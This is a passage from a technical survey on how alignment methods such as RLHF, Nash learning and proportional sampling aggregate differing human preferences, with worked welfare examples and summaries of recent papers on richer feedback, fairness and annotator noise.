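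The 2023 experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the opponent. All eight policies in the table of mixture weights learned from their own new responses, with the same preference model, λ and number of steps, and differed only in their opponent. The policy that always played against π_ref was by far the worst, losing to the self-play policy 79% of the time. Fresh data alone therefore cannot explain the results, and a moving opponent helped.

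That still doesn't show that the equilibrium was responsible. Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy trained against π_ref may have exploited flaws in the preference model specific to that opponent. But that policy also scored lowest of all the trained policies against π_ref, the opponent it was trained to beat, with 93% compared to 98% for self-play. This suggests that the problem was a weak training signal instead. Once a policy beats its opponent almost every time, a good answer and an excellent one get nearly the same score. A stronger opponent would fix this even if preferences had no cycles.

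The newer experiments are even weaker evidence about the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues, in their main comparison, and Nan and colleagues both took their training preferences from a scalar reward model. Such preferences cannot form a cycle, and the response with the highest reward beats every other, so without a KL penalty Nash learning and RLHF would have the same target policy. The differences in these tables must come mostly from how each method samples, how large its steps are, how stable it is and how it applies the penalty. INPO's lead over XPO is an example, because XPO drew half of its responses from the reference policy.

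Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024) extended Nash-MD to conversations of several turns in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*. In an environment with an explicit reward, their method performed as well as reinforcement learning on that reward, though it used only preferences. Aiming for an equilibrium therefore need not reduce performance when a scalar reward is adequate, but this result doesn't show that it helps when a scalar reward is inadequate.

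Ahmed and colleagues trained on PairRM, a pairwise judge that can produce cycles. It produced them in only 1.4% of triples of responses, and a Bradley–Terry model could reproduce its win rates to within about 3 percentage points on average. So even with this judge, the equilibrium had little chance to differ from what a scalar reward would recommend.

### Win rates, welfare and adoption

Another limitation of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard is that they compare each model with fixed answers, so a policy could do well on them and still lose badly to some other policy. An equilibrium policy should hold up against even its strongest rival. The 2023 table of results between all pairs of policies is a better test of this, though it covers only the rivals that the researchers trained.

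None of these language-model experiments measures population welfare. The judges were models, and no one asked a sample of people how much each answer was worth to them. A policy that omitted the Pell Grant could win most of these comparisons. Ahmed and colleagues came closest to testing a population, using continuations of film reviews and three simulated groups that favoured detailed, concise or balanced text. They varied the groups' shares and found that the robust policy beat the ordinary Nash policy under at least 77% of the mixtures in every setting of one large test. This test also counted wins and did not measure how much each group gained. The coffee study by Brodkey and colleagues computed welfare under Nash learning, but it had four options and trained no language model.

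Nash learning is also still not a standard alignment technique. The October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues lists supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO as the standard ones. The experiments above are research runs, mostly on small models, and none documents a deployed product trained by Nash learning.

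## The case for asking people for more than one comparison

All the methods so far learn from the same anonymous comparisons, which limits how much a better aggregation rule can gain. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but replacing RLHF with it raises the guaranteed share of welfare by a factor of at most about two at β = 4.6, with independent draws and no KL limit. Closing the rest of the gap requires different data, so critics of both methods argue that developers should change what they ask people.

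### What a second and a third answer reveal

Suppose each person compares a and b several times, and their answers are independent given their utilities. At β = 4.6, four very different populations give almost the same result on the first question:

| Population | Picks a once | Same answer twice | Picks a three times | Picks b three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values a at 0.500 and b at 0.504 | 49.6% | 50% | 12% | 13% |
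| 49.6% value only a, at 1; 50.4% value only b, at 1 | 49.6% | 98% | 48% | 49% |
| 18% value a at 1; 82% value b at 0.1 | 49.6% | 61% | 22% | 19% |
| 19.5% value b at 1; 80.5% value a at 0.1 | 49.6% | 61% | 19% | 24% |

A second answer from each person distinguishes the first two populations. People who barely care contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong views almost never do. The difference matters because giving each person their favourite would raise average welfare from about 0.5 to 1 in the population with strong views, but would barely raise it in the other.

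Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) generalise this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. The rate at which two different people disagree about a pair, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement. They define this as the variance across people of each person's average answer, counting a as +1 and b as −1. Persistent disagreement is about 0.96 in the second population and zero in the first.

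Asking people the same question again cannot separate those who choose inconsistently from those who have no preference and pick at random because they have to answer, but letting them abstain can. In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per question, Saravanan and colleagues tried to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, to personalise, or to ask again. Anonymous answers alone did little better than guessing, and only repeats and abstentions together reliably identified all three cases.

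Asking people the same question twice still doesn't show which side has the stronger preferences. The share of people who pick a twice, minus the share who pick b twice, is always one less than twice a's win rate, which the developer already knew. Asking a third time does help. In the third population, the people who love a pick it every time, so more people pick a all three times than pick b all three times, even though a gets fewer votes. Comparing a with two different responses also helps, as in the coin-flip population, where a won both comparisons more often than any other response did.

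### How many repeats a ranking needs

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from an identity. If a person picks a over b with probability p, the utility gap between them is

u(a) − u(b) = (1/β) · [(p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …]

Here p² is the chance of picking a twice in a row, p³ the chance of picking it three times, and so on. A developer can estimate each term by counting streaks and averaging over people, without estimating anyone's p. With d answers per person, the sum stops after d terms. In the third population, where a's true lead in average welfare is 0.098, the estimated lead is −0.002 with one answer, practically zero with three, 0.004 with four and 0.029 with ten. The sign is right from the fourth answer on, but the estimate needs far more answers to approach the true size, because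 it takes many answers to tell how close to certain someone is when they pick a 99% of the time.

The number of repeats that guarantees a correct ranking grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average welfare between two options. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better, because the outcome of d comparisons depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to the d-th power, and two populations can share all of these averages and still have opposite rankings. A natural alternative is to estimate each person's utility gap, cap the estimate at 1 and average the results. This needs a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², because the cap lowers the estimates for people with strong preferences.

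Most people don't need to make many comparisons. One version of the method randomly chooses how many comparisons to ask of each person and gives extra weight to the rare long series. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person. But the theory assumes that the developer knows β and that β is the same for everyone.

### Choosing among three responses

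A developer can also learn more from each answer by showing more responses. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Chidambaram and colleagues show that two-way labels mix together hidden groups of annotators with different tastes, and propose asking for feedback on three responses (ternary feedback) instead. Their method alternates between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and refitting each group's preferences.

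Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a related result without groups. They assume that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, so that liking one response can go with liking or disliking another. If all responses have the same average utility, every pair splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. When people pick the best of three responses, a, b and c, the correlations affect the results. If tastes for the three are independent, each wins a third of the time. If a and b are nearly the same answer, c wins half the time and a and b win a quarter each. Best-of-three choices identify all the averages and correlations, up to a change of scale and a shift common to all responses, even if every choice comes from a different person.

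To test this, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a person's ranking of four items to predict their choice between two others. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, and the same model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time. The gains were smaller on real data. On a survey where everyone ranked the same kinds of sushi, accuracy was 68%, against 66% for a standard model without correlations. On jokes and films, the two models' accuracies were within about a percentage point.

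The correlations matter most when choosing several items at once. For a two-item sushi menu, the standard model picked two kinds of tuna. The correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which some people love and others dislike, and more people found their favourite on the menu. Three-way choices add less when picking a single response. Under a normal distribution, the response with the higher average utility wins most direct comparisons, so pairwise comparisons are enough to rank the responses correctly.

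### When one comparison is enough

Under other assumptions, even one comparison per person is enough. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as a list of d numerical features and a person's utility as a weighted sum of those features, where the weights form a unit vector θ. The developer can ask about any direction q by presenting a pair of responses whose features differ in that direction, and the person answers yes if θ · q is positive.

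If the developer draws q at random from all directions and averages the q's to which a person would say yes, the result points exactly along θ. Averaging over people gives

average θ = (1/c) · average of (answer × q)

where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and c is a known constant that depends only on d. One question per person therefore reveals the average θ, which is all one needs to compute the average welfare of any response. The number of people required grows in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

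This does not contradict the lower bound for single comparisons, because fixing the length of θ means that everyone cares equally strongly overall. In the coin-flip populations, most people cared little about every response on offer. Here, someone with mild views on one question must have strong views on another, which the developer can also ask. But a real developer may not be able to write pairs of answers that differ in whichever direction it chooses, and people's preferences may not be equally strong.

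One comparison per person cannot reveal inequality, even in this model. If half of the people have weights θ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, every question splits them evenly, whatever θ is. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, and so does one graded question asking whether they prefer a response *strongly*, for almost any definition of "strongly". Ge and colleagues give sample sizes only for the ordinary comparisons. Learning averages and variances from two questions per person takes on the order of d · log d voters, but learning finer detail takes many more. For the third moment, which describes how lopsided preferences are, their bound on the number of voters grows like d² with three questions per person and like d¹¹ with two. They prove these results mathematically and report no experiments.

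### Timing the answer

People usually decide faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to measure intensity from one anonymous choice per person. Its drift-diffusion model, a standard one in psychology, treats a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the utility gap v. The person chooses when the walk reaches +b or −b. The chance of picking the better response is then σ(2bv), so without the response times the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with β = 2b.

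The average decision time is b · tanh(bv)/v. At β = 4.6, that is 2.3 time units for a gap of 1 and 5.2 for a gap of 0.1. In the population where 18% love option a and 82% mildly prefer option b, votes for a take 4.1 units on average and votes for b take 5.2. This difference in decision times shows which side has more at stake, even though the win rate is close to a tie.

Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weighting of votes by time whose average equals the average utility gap for every population, and show how to estimate b from the times alone. With enough data, the distortion falls to 1, meaning no welfare is lost.

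They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of 98 separately fitted preference vectors. From 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate that used response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, while the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These are angular errors of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees, so the choice-only estimate was already close. Comparing two long chatbot answers is also a very different task, in which time spent reading could easily obscure time spent deciding. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet test the method on them.

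### Keeping a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning to detect disagreement in ordinary comparisons. They train the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The predicted chance that y beats y' is the chance that a score drawn from the distribution for y exceeds one drawn from the distribution for y'.

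Suppose scores are normally distributed and two responses both average 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Against a weak rival that averages −1 and a strong one that averages 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first response wins 92% and 8% of the time respectively, and the second wins 69% and 31%. A scalar reward would give the two responses the same score, but the distributional model shows that judgements of the second vary much more. A developer can then investigate such responses, or train cautiously by raising a low percentile of the score instead of its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the method could uncover data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and that cautious training made a chatbot harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

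The spread is a useful warning, but we can't infer its cause from the spread alone, because careless annotators and a divided public can produce the same 69%. The calculation also assumes that the scores of different responses vary independently, and the best-of-three results show that we can't confirm this from pairwise data in a normal model.

### Whose feedback to buy next

Human labels cost money, so a developer may use a language model to predict most people's choices and pay for only some real ones. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to spend such a budget. For each person, they define a utility U between 0 and 1 that measures how accurately the training labels match that person's preferences. Their method repeatedly buys the label with the highest value of roughly

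expected error of the predicted label × the person's weight × (U + 0.5)^(ρ−1)

The developer can use the weight to favour a chosen group, and a lower ρ favours people whose preferences the labels represent badly. At ρ = −5, a label for someone with U = 0.7 gets 2.5 times the priority of an equally uncertain label for someone with U = 0.9.

In tests on four collections of simulated personas, using true labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive accuracy between a policy trained only on predicted labels and one trained only on true labels. These runs used ρ = −5 and gave a target group double weight. "Utility" here means label accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would be more satisfied with the resulting answers. The true labels came from existing datasets of synthetic preferences rather than from asking new people.

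### Costs and objections

To use repeated comparisons, the developer must know which answers came from the same person, and a linked record of someone's judgements on politics or health is sensitive. Response times and best-of-three choices avoid this problem. Repeats are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that one early release of Chatbot Arena data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and the method needs several votes on the same prompt. Repeated answers are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who sees a pair twice may remember the first answer and repeat it, which would look like a strong preference.

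Measuring intensity gives people a reason to exaggerate, because if "strongly prefer" counts for more, a person who wants influence can say it every time. Response times are just as easy to fake. At β = 4.6, if someone votes in a twentieth of the time a strong preference usually takes, the timing formula gives that vote about 34 times the weight of one cast at the usual speed. Even an honest but hasty annotator could therefore distort the average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

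Each method also fills in missing information with an assumption about people. Using repeated comparisons requires assuming a shared β, which comparisons alone cannot confirm. Response times could in principle distinguish carelessness from weak preference, since careless people answer quickly and undecided people slowly, but the estimator assumes that everyone has the same threshold b. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution, which b represents, may vary between annotators and over time.

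The gain may also be small in practice. Shirali and colleagues examined Pew opinion polls on political and social questions and found that ranking the options by Borda score and by average utility gave the same order in most cases and a different one in a few. Richer feedback is worth collecting only where strong minority preferences conflict with mild majority ones, and a developer may need a small sample of it to find those cases.

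### What richer data leave open

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's utilities would not determine which response to give. With the 18% who value a at 1 and the 82% who value b at 0.1, average utility is 0.18 for a and 0.082 for b, but a gives most people nothing. Ge and colleagues consider, among other objectives, average utility minus α times its standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.38 for a and 0.038 for b, so b becomes the better choice for any α above about 0.28. Asking more questions would give more precise estimates of these averages and deviations, but it would not show what α should be.

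The same is true of decisions about whom to ask. Ding and colleagues let the designer choose both ρ and the group weights, and these choices can conflict. They prove that if one allocation of labels is uniquely best for the worst-represented person, a sufficiently negative ρ leads to that allocation, whatever weights the designer gives everyone else.

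## The case against average welfare under a single policy

Critics of RLHF and Nash learning argue that both methods optimise the wrong objective when groups of people want different answers. For example, the question of which drink to suggest has no correct answer. If 60% of people want a and 40% want b, both methods always give a when there is no KL penalty, so the 40% never get the answer they want.

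Better data would not change this if the goal is average welfare. Suppose everyone values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. A policy that gives a with probability p has an average welfare of

0.6 · p + 0.4 · (1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1. The average welfare of a mixture is just the average over its responses, so some single response always does at least as well as any mixture. The objection is therefore to the goal as well as to the methods.

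### Three ways to rank the same policies

Economists also combine people's utilities in other ways, such as judging a policy by its worst-off group or using the Nash product, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them. For the two groups here, the Nash product is the majority's utility to the power 0.6 times the minority's to the power 0.4. It has no special connection to Nash learning.

| Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average | Nash product | Worst-off |
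|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0 | **0.60** | 0 | 0 |
| a 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | **0.51** | 0.40 |
| a 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

Each criterion has a different optimal policy among the mixtures of a and b. The policy that maximises the Nash product gives each answer in proportion to its support.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average. They prove, under weak technical conditions, that a weighted sum of utilities (plus a constant) is the only way of combining them that ranks responses the same way for every set of utilities consistent with the choices. Equal weights per person then give the average. Adding 1 to both of the minority's utilities shows how the others fail. "Always a" now gives the two groups 1 and 1, while the 50–50 policy gives 0.5 and 1.5. All three criteria then choose "always a", although nobody's preferences have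 changed.

This argument is less decisive than it looks. Distortion is informative only if a utility of zero means a worthless response, and in that case the developer isn't free to add 1. The average also depends on the scale of each person's utilities, which the developer cannot confirm from their choices. Doubling the minority's utilities would make "always b" the best policy.

### Matching the shares

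Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. They want the policy to reproduce the preference shares instead:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ_z exp(r(z))

With two responses and an exact Bradley–Terry fit, this gives a 60% of the time and b 40%. The usual KL penalty does so only by coincidence, because the result also depends on π_ref and λ:

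| How often π_ref gives a | After RLHF with λ = 1 | After RLHF with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

A heavy penalty preserves whatever bias the starting model had, and a light one exaggerates the majority. The authors replace the penalty with the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and maximise

Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − log π(y)]

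This equals a constant minus the KL divergence between π and the matching policy, so the matching policy is the unique optimum. They also prove that −log π is the only penalty that works for every reward, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum.

The method produced gibberish when applied directly to language models, because almost all possible strings of text are meaningless and the entropy term rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step.) Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

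The experiment measured the mismatch between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's. On Llama-2-7B, the revised method reduced this mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 at λ = 1 and from 1.53 to 1.33 at λ = 0.1. The remaining mismatch was large, and answers became much longer. The target was a reward model's preferences, so the test doesn't show that the policy reflected a population's preferences.

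Matching individual responses also penalises answers that have fewer paraphrases. If b has ten equally popular wordings and a has only one, the formula assigns only 13% probability to a, though 60% of people still prefer a to b. The shares that matter are those of substantive answers, with all wordings of the same answer counted together.

### Estimating groups from comparisons alone

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups people by their favourite response. If a share s(y) of the population ranks y first, a policy is proportional when it gives y with probability s(y). This is the same as picking a person at random and giving their favourite, which voting theorists call random dictatorship.

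Pairwise comparisons do not reveal these shares. Add a compromise response c and consider two populations who choose without noise:

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| a, then c, then b | 60% | 20% |
| b, then c, then a | 40% | 0% |
| c, then a, then b | 0% | 40% |
| b, then a, then c | 0% | 40% |

In both populations, a beats b, a beats c and c beats b, each with 60% of the vote. But a is the favourite of 60% of people in the first and only 20% in the second.

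The comparisons do limit each share. If 60% of people prefer a to c, at most 40% can have c as their favourite. So s(y) is at most m(y), y's lowest win rate against any other response. Here m is 0.6 for a and 0.4 for both b and c. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to m(y), so a gets 43% and b and c get 29% each. In either population, every group's favourite then appears at least 71% as often as it would under exact proportionality.

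They prove that their method satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it too.
- **Proportional alignment:** each group's favourite gets at least some fraction of its fair share. They write this fraction as α.
- **Bounded manipulation:** a group with share s cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + s)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

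RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty fail the last two axioms. A method that always gives the response that beats every other by majority also fails proportional alignment, because it would never give b in the 60–40 example.

The guarantee can be weak. With M possible responses, no method that learns from pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, and M is enormous for a language model. But Kim and colleagues can calculate a better bound for a particular set of comparisons, and α can reach 1 when only two responses are serious contenders.

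The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77% of comparisons against a film picked at random, but both had an α of zero, so at least one group's favourite never appeared. The proportional policy had an α of 0.49 and won 60%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences simulated by GPT-4.1. When groups differed over writing style, the method had an α of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO, and the win rates were nearly the same. When groups differed in expertise, the α values were nearly equal (0.14 against 0.13).

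### Objections to proportional sampling

The cost in win rate is no accident. In the 60–40 example, always giving a satisfies 60% of users, while proportional sampling satisfies

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

The minority gets its answer more often, but more people overall get the answer they like less.

Proportional sampling can also exclude a good compromise. Suppose everyone in the first population values c at 0.65, and still values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0. Always giving c is then the best policy by all three welfare criteria, but exactly proportional sampling never gives c because it is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition uses only first choices.

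But a compromise isn't always better. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally sized groups choosing the length of a summary. One group values a long summary at 4, and another values a short one at 4. Both value a medium one at 1, and the third group slightly prefers medium. When comparisons are sampled evenly, DPO favours the medium summary, even though its average utility is 1 and the long and short summaries each average 1.33. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that Borda's rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

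A 60–40 split can also arise when groups agree. At β = 4.6, this would happen if everyone valued a 0.088 more than b and chose with some noise. Sampling answers in proportion to the split would then give everyone the worse answer 40% of the time. The loss would be small here, but it could be large if the noise came from careless annotators.

Proportional sampling is wrong for factual questions. If 40% of people believe something false, a model should not assert it in 40% of its answers. Xiao and colleagues say that matching should apply only where there is no single correct answer, so the developer has to decide which questions those are.

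### Voting over policies

So far, fairness has meant giving each response its share. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) instead ask how people would vote over whole policies. They consider an agent that takes an action in each of a series of states. Everyone faces the same environment but has a different reward function. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a *polytope*, a convex shape with flat sides, and each person's expected reward is linear in these frequencies.

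There are infinitely many policies, so nobody can list them in order. The paper instead defines a person's rank for a policy as the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies the person likes less. These ranks stay the same if someone doubles their rewards or adds a constant, so the method does not need to compare utilities between people.

For a single prompt with two responses, the polytope is just the line of possible values of p, the probability of a. A majority member ranks a policy at p, and a minority member ranks it at 1 − p. Different voting rules then give different results:

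- Borda's rule adds up the ranks and chooses p = 1.
- *Quantile fairness*, which makes the lowest rank as high as possible, chooses p = 0.5.
- The *proportional veto core* lets any x% of people veto x% of the policies. The majority vetoes every policy with p below 0.6 and the minority every policy with p above 0.6, so only p = 0.6 survives.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that quantile fairness gives much stronger guarantees over a polytope than over a finite list of candidates. With a finite list, every candidate may be somebody's last choice. A polytope is convex, so any flat cut through its centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. The policy at the centre is therefore at least as good for each person as about 37% of all policies, however many people there are. In the paper's experiments, quantile fairness looked especially attractive when the rules were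 compared by how fairly each one treated people.

Duplicates also cause a problem for volume. If we add a paraphrase of b to the 60–40 example, the line of policies becomes a triangle, and most of its area consists of policies that rarely give a. The only policy left in the veto core gives a with probability 0.37 instead of 0.6. Borda and approval voting are also computationally hard here, and the paper solves them with integer programming. A language model has far too many states for this to work unless they are simplified.

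### Keeping several reward functions

A developer could also avoid combining preferences into one reward, as Daniel Halpern and three colleagues propose in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They train a small ensemble of reward functions, each with its own policy. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that favour the first equals the share of annotators who do.

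Five reward functions can reproduce the 60–40 split, with three favouring a and two favouring b. An ensemble can also represent the earlier Condorcet cycle, which no single reward function could fit. Twenty functions, divided 7, 7, 5 and 1 among the population's four rankings, reproduce every win rate exactly. The paper proves that, in general, an ensemble needs at most on the order of 1/ε functions to achieve an average calibration error of ε, and that it can leave out extreme outliers with little loss of calibration.

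The method does not require the developer to know who gave which answer. But in the example of the two populations with responses a, b and c, a different ensemble of five functions can match each population, and both ensembles are perfectly calibrated to the same comparisons. A calibrated ensemble may therefore contain points of view that nobody holds.

### Offering several answers

An ensemble still leaves open which policy should answer a particular user. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, have the model give k answers and let the user pick the best. They want that answer to match or beat the single answer of any rival policy as often as possible.

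Nash learning gains nothing from the extra answers here because it gives answer a every time. A rival that always gives b satisfies 40% of users better, however many copies of a the model offers. If the model instead draws two answers independently, each a with probability 55% and b otherwise, the user's pick is at least as good as any rival's answer 88% of the time.

The main theorem is that for every k there is a policy whose k independent draws reach a rate of k/(k + 1) against any rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general. The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one response, and a player wins if the user strictly prefers their response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. At most one player can win, and all have the same chance, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can gain by switching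 policies, so any rival beats all k draws from this policy with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

A 90% guarantee takes nine answers and a 99% guarantee takes 99. The policy must also suit the number of answers users will read. If the developer trains the policy for nine answers and a user reads only one, the guarantee drops to 10%. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models. They acknowledge that users may not want to read many answers and that an automated selector would make mistakes.

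Another way to involve the user is to ask for their priorities in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trains one model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". An adversary keeps shifting the training towards the mixtures of priorities that the model currently handles worst. In tests on dialogue and summarisation with up to three objectives, this method gave the best range of trade-offs on most tasks and took less than half the training time of the fastest alternative.

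Both approaches can reinforce what people already believe. A user who picks from nine answers may choose the one that agrees with them, and that choice would count as a success under Cai and Zheng's measure even if the answer is false. A user who can set the weight on harmlessness can also set it to zero. Shirali and colleagues argue that one policy for everyone may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Their argument is strong for medical or factual questions but weak for matters of taste, such as choosing a drink.

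### Limiting harm across many questions

The 60–40 example has only one question, so one group's gain is always the other's loss. Over many questions, each group can get the answers it prefers on the questions it cares about most. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures welfare over everything a model will be asked, relative to tossing a coin between two options on each question.

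Suppose two questions are equally common. On the first, the 60% group gains 1 from its preferred option and the 40% group gains 0.2 from the other. On the second, the 60% group gains 0.2 from its preferred option and the 40% group gains 1 from the other.

| Policy | 60% group | 40% group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority on both questions | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Sample in proportion to support | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.012 |
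| Maximise average welfare | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Maximising average welfare lets each group decide the question it cares about, which leaves both better off than a coin toss would. Proportional sampling ignores how much each group has at stake, so it leaves the minority worse off than a coin toss. This comparison is the best reply to critics of average welfare, but maximising average welfare requires the developer to know how strongly people feel, and the groups' stakes may not balance across questions.

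The framework assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. A policy's *impact* is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is the average, over all questions, of the product of two quantities: the difference in that feature between the two options, and the policy's probability of choosing the first option minus one half. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

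The main theorem shows that the achievable impacts form a convex polytope, and that every impact inside it corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's relevant parameters. Maximising average welfare is therefore a linear problem, even if the developer sets a floor on each person's welfare. The solution with a floor also maximises a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. In the two-question example, a floor of zero does not reduce average welfare. With only the original 60–40 question, the same floor would force the model to choose between the two answers with equal probability.

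Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to people's choices in four areas and calculated how much of the best achievable average welfare random dictatorship would lose:

| Choices about | Average welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 16% |
| Responses from language models | 26% |
| Distributing donated food | 31% |
| Trolley problems | 42% |

In the worst case, it can lose almost all welfare, when a small group feels strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Its advantage is that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. The paper also shows that answering with exactly the probabilities fitted by RLHF has the same effect on welfare as following a randomly chosen annotator on each question. Matching preference shares, as Xiao and colleagues propose, should therefore cause similar welfare losses.

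For the language-model responses, the researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators. Some annotators did worse than with a coin toss under each of three policies: the one with the highest average welfare, RLHF, and random dictatorship. Floors removed the largest losses but lowered average welfare, and most of that reduction came from protecting a small number of people. The researchers calculated these results from the estimated preferences, which predicted about 75% of held-out choices. They did not train a language model under the floors.

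### Learning the average from groups

Maximising average welfare across groups requires data on each group, and Shirali and colleagues find a conflict in how direct methods such as DPO can use them. Suppose every comparison comes with one label from each of several equally large groups. If the groups' reward gaps between y and y' are g₁, g₂ and so on, then

P(all choose y) / P(all choose y') = exp(g₁ + g₂ + …)

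because each group's own odds are exp(g). The unanimous comparisons therefore behave as if they came from a single person whose reward is the sum of the groups' rewards. Training on them alone gives a *consistent* method, which means that it finds the policy with the best average reward if there are enough data.

But it discards the comparisons on which groups disagree, and these are most of the data. Two groups whose gaps are 3 and −1 agree only 29% of the time, and ten indifferent groups agree on average once in 512 comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent direct loss can use the discarded comparisons. They also offer a correction to DPO that needs only a second label from the same person, but it is approximate.

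For a method to be both consistent and efficient, a developer has to train a separate reward model for each group, which takes more compute and storage. The developer could also use those models to set a minimum level of welfare for each group or to give the groups different answers, so the choice between these goals would no longer depend on what a direct loss can learn.

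## What real data say about noise, cycles and welfare

The choice between these methods depends partly on facts about people and datasets. A high β worsens every method's worst case, Nash learning differs from optimising a scalar reward when preferences contain Condorcet cycles, and RLHF's exponential loss occurs only if the data include comparisons of responses that the model almost never gives. The evidence on all three is limited, and much of it comes from studies designed for other purposes.

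### How sharp are real choices?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbot answers that use stored facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of answers again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

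If someone picks the better response with probability p, and their two answers are independent, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 74% gives a p of about 85%, so β times the utility gap is about 1.7. To get β itself, we have to guess how large a gap "much better" stands for on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Utility gap behind "much better" | Implied β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Worst case for RLHF with a KL limit and mismatched data |
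|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.23 | at least 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.82 | at least 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 3.41 | at least 38 |

If zero means a worthless answer, two competent answers are unlikely to differ by the whole scale, so the top row is probably too optimistic. But 46 "much better" judgements from ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had also selected pairs with large differences, and they counted a participant who switched to "about the same" as having changed their mind.

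Repeated ratings give another estimate of noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where one person scored nearly the same content twice on a scale from 0 to 100. It uses two public datasets, PRISM (ratings of chatbot answers) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful prompts are). The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

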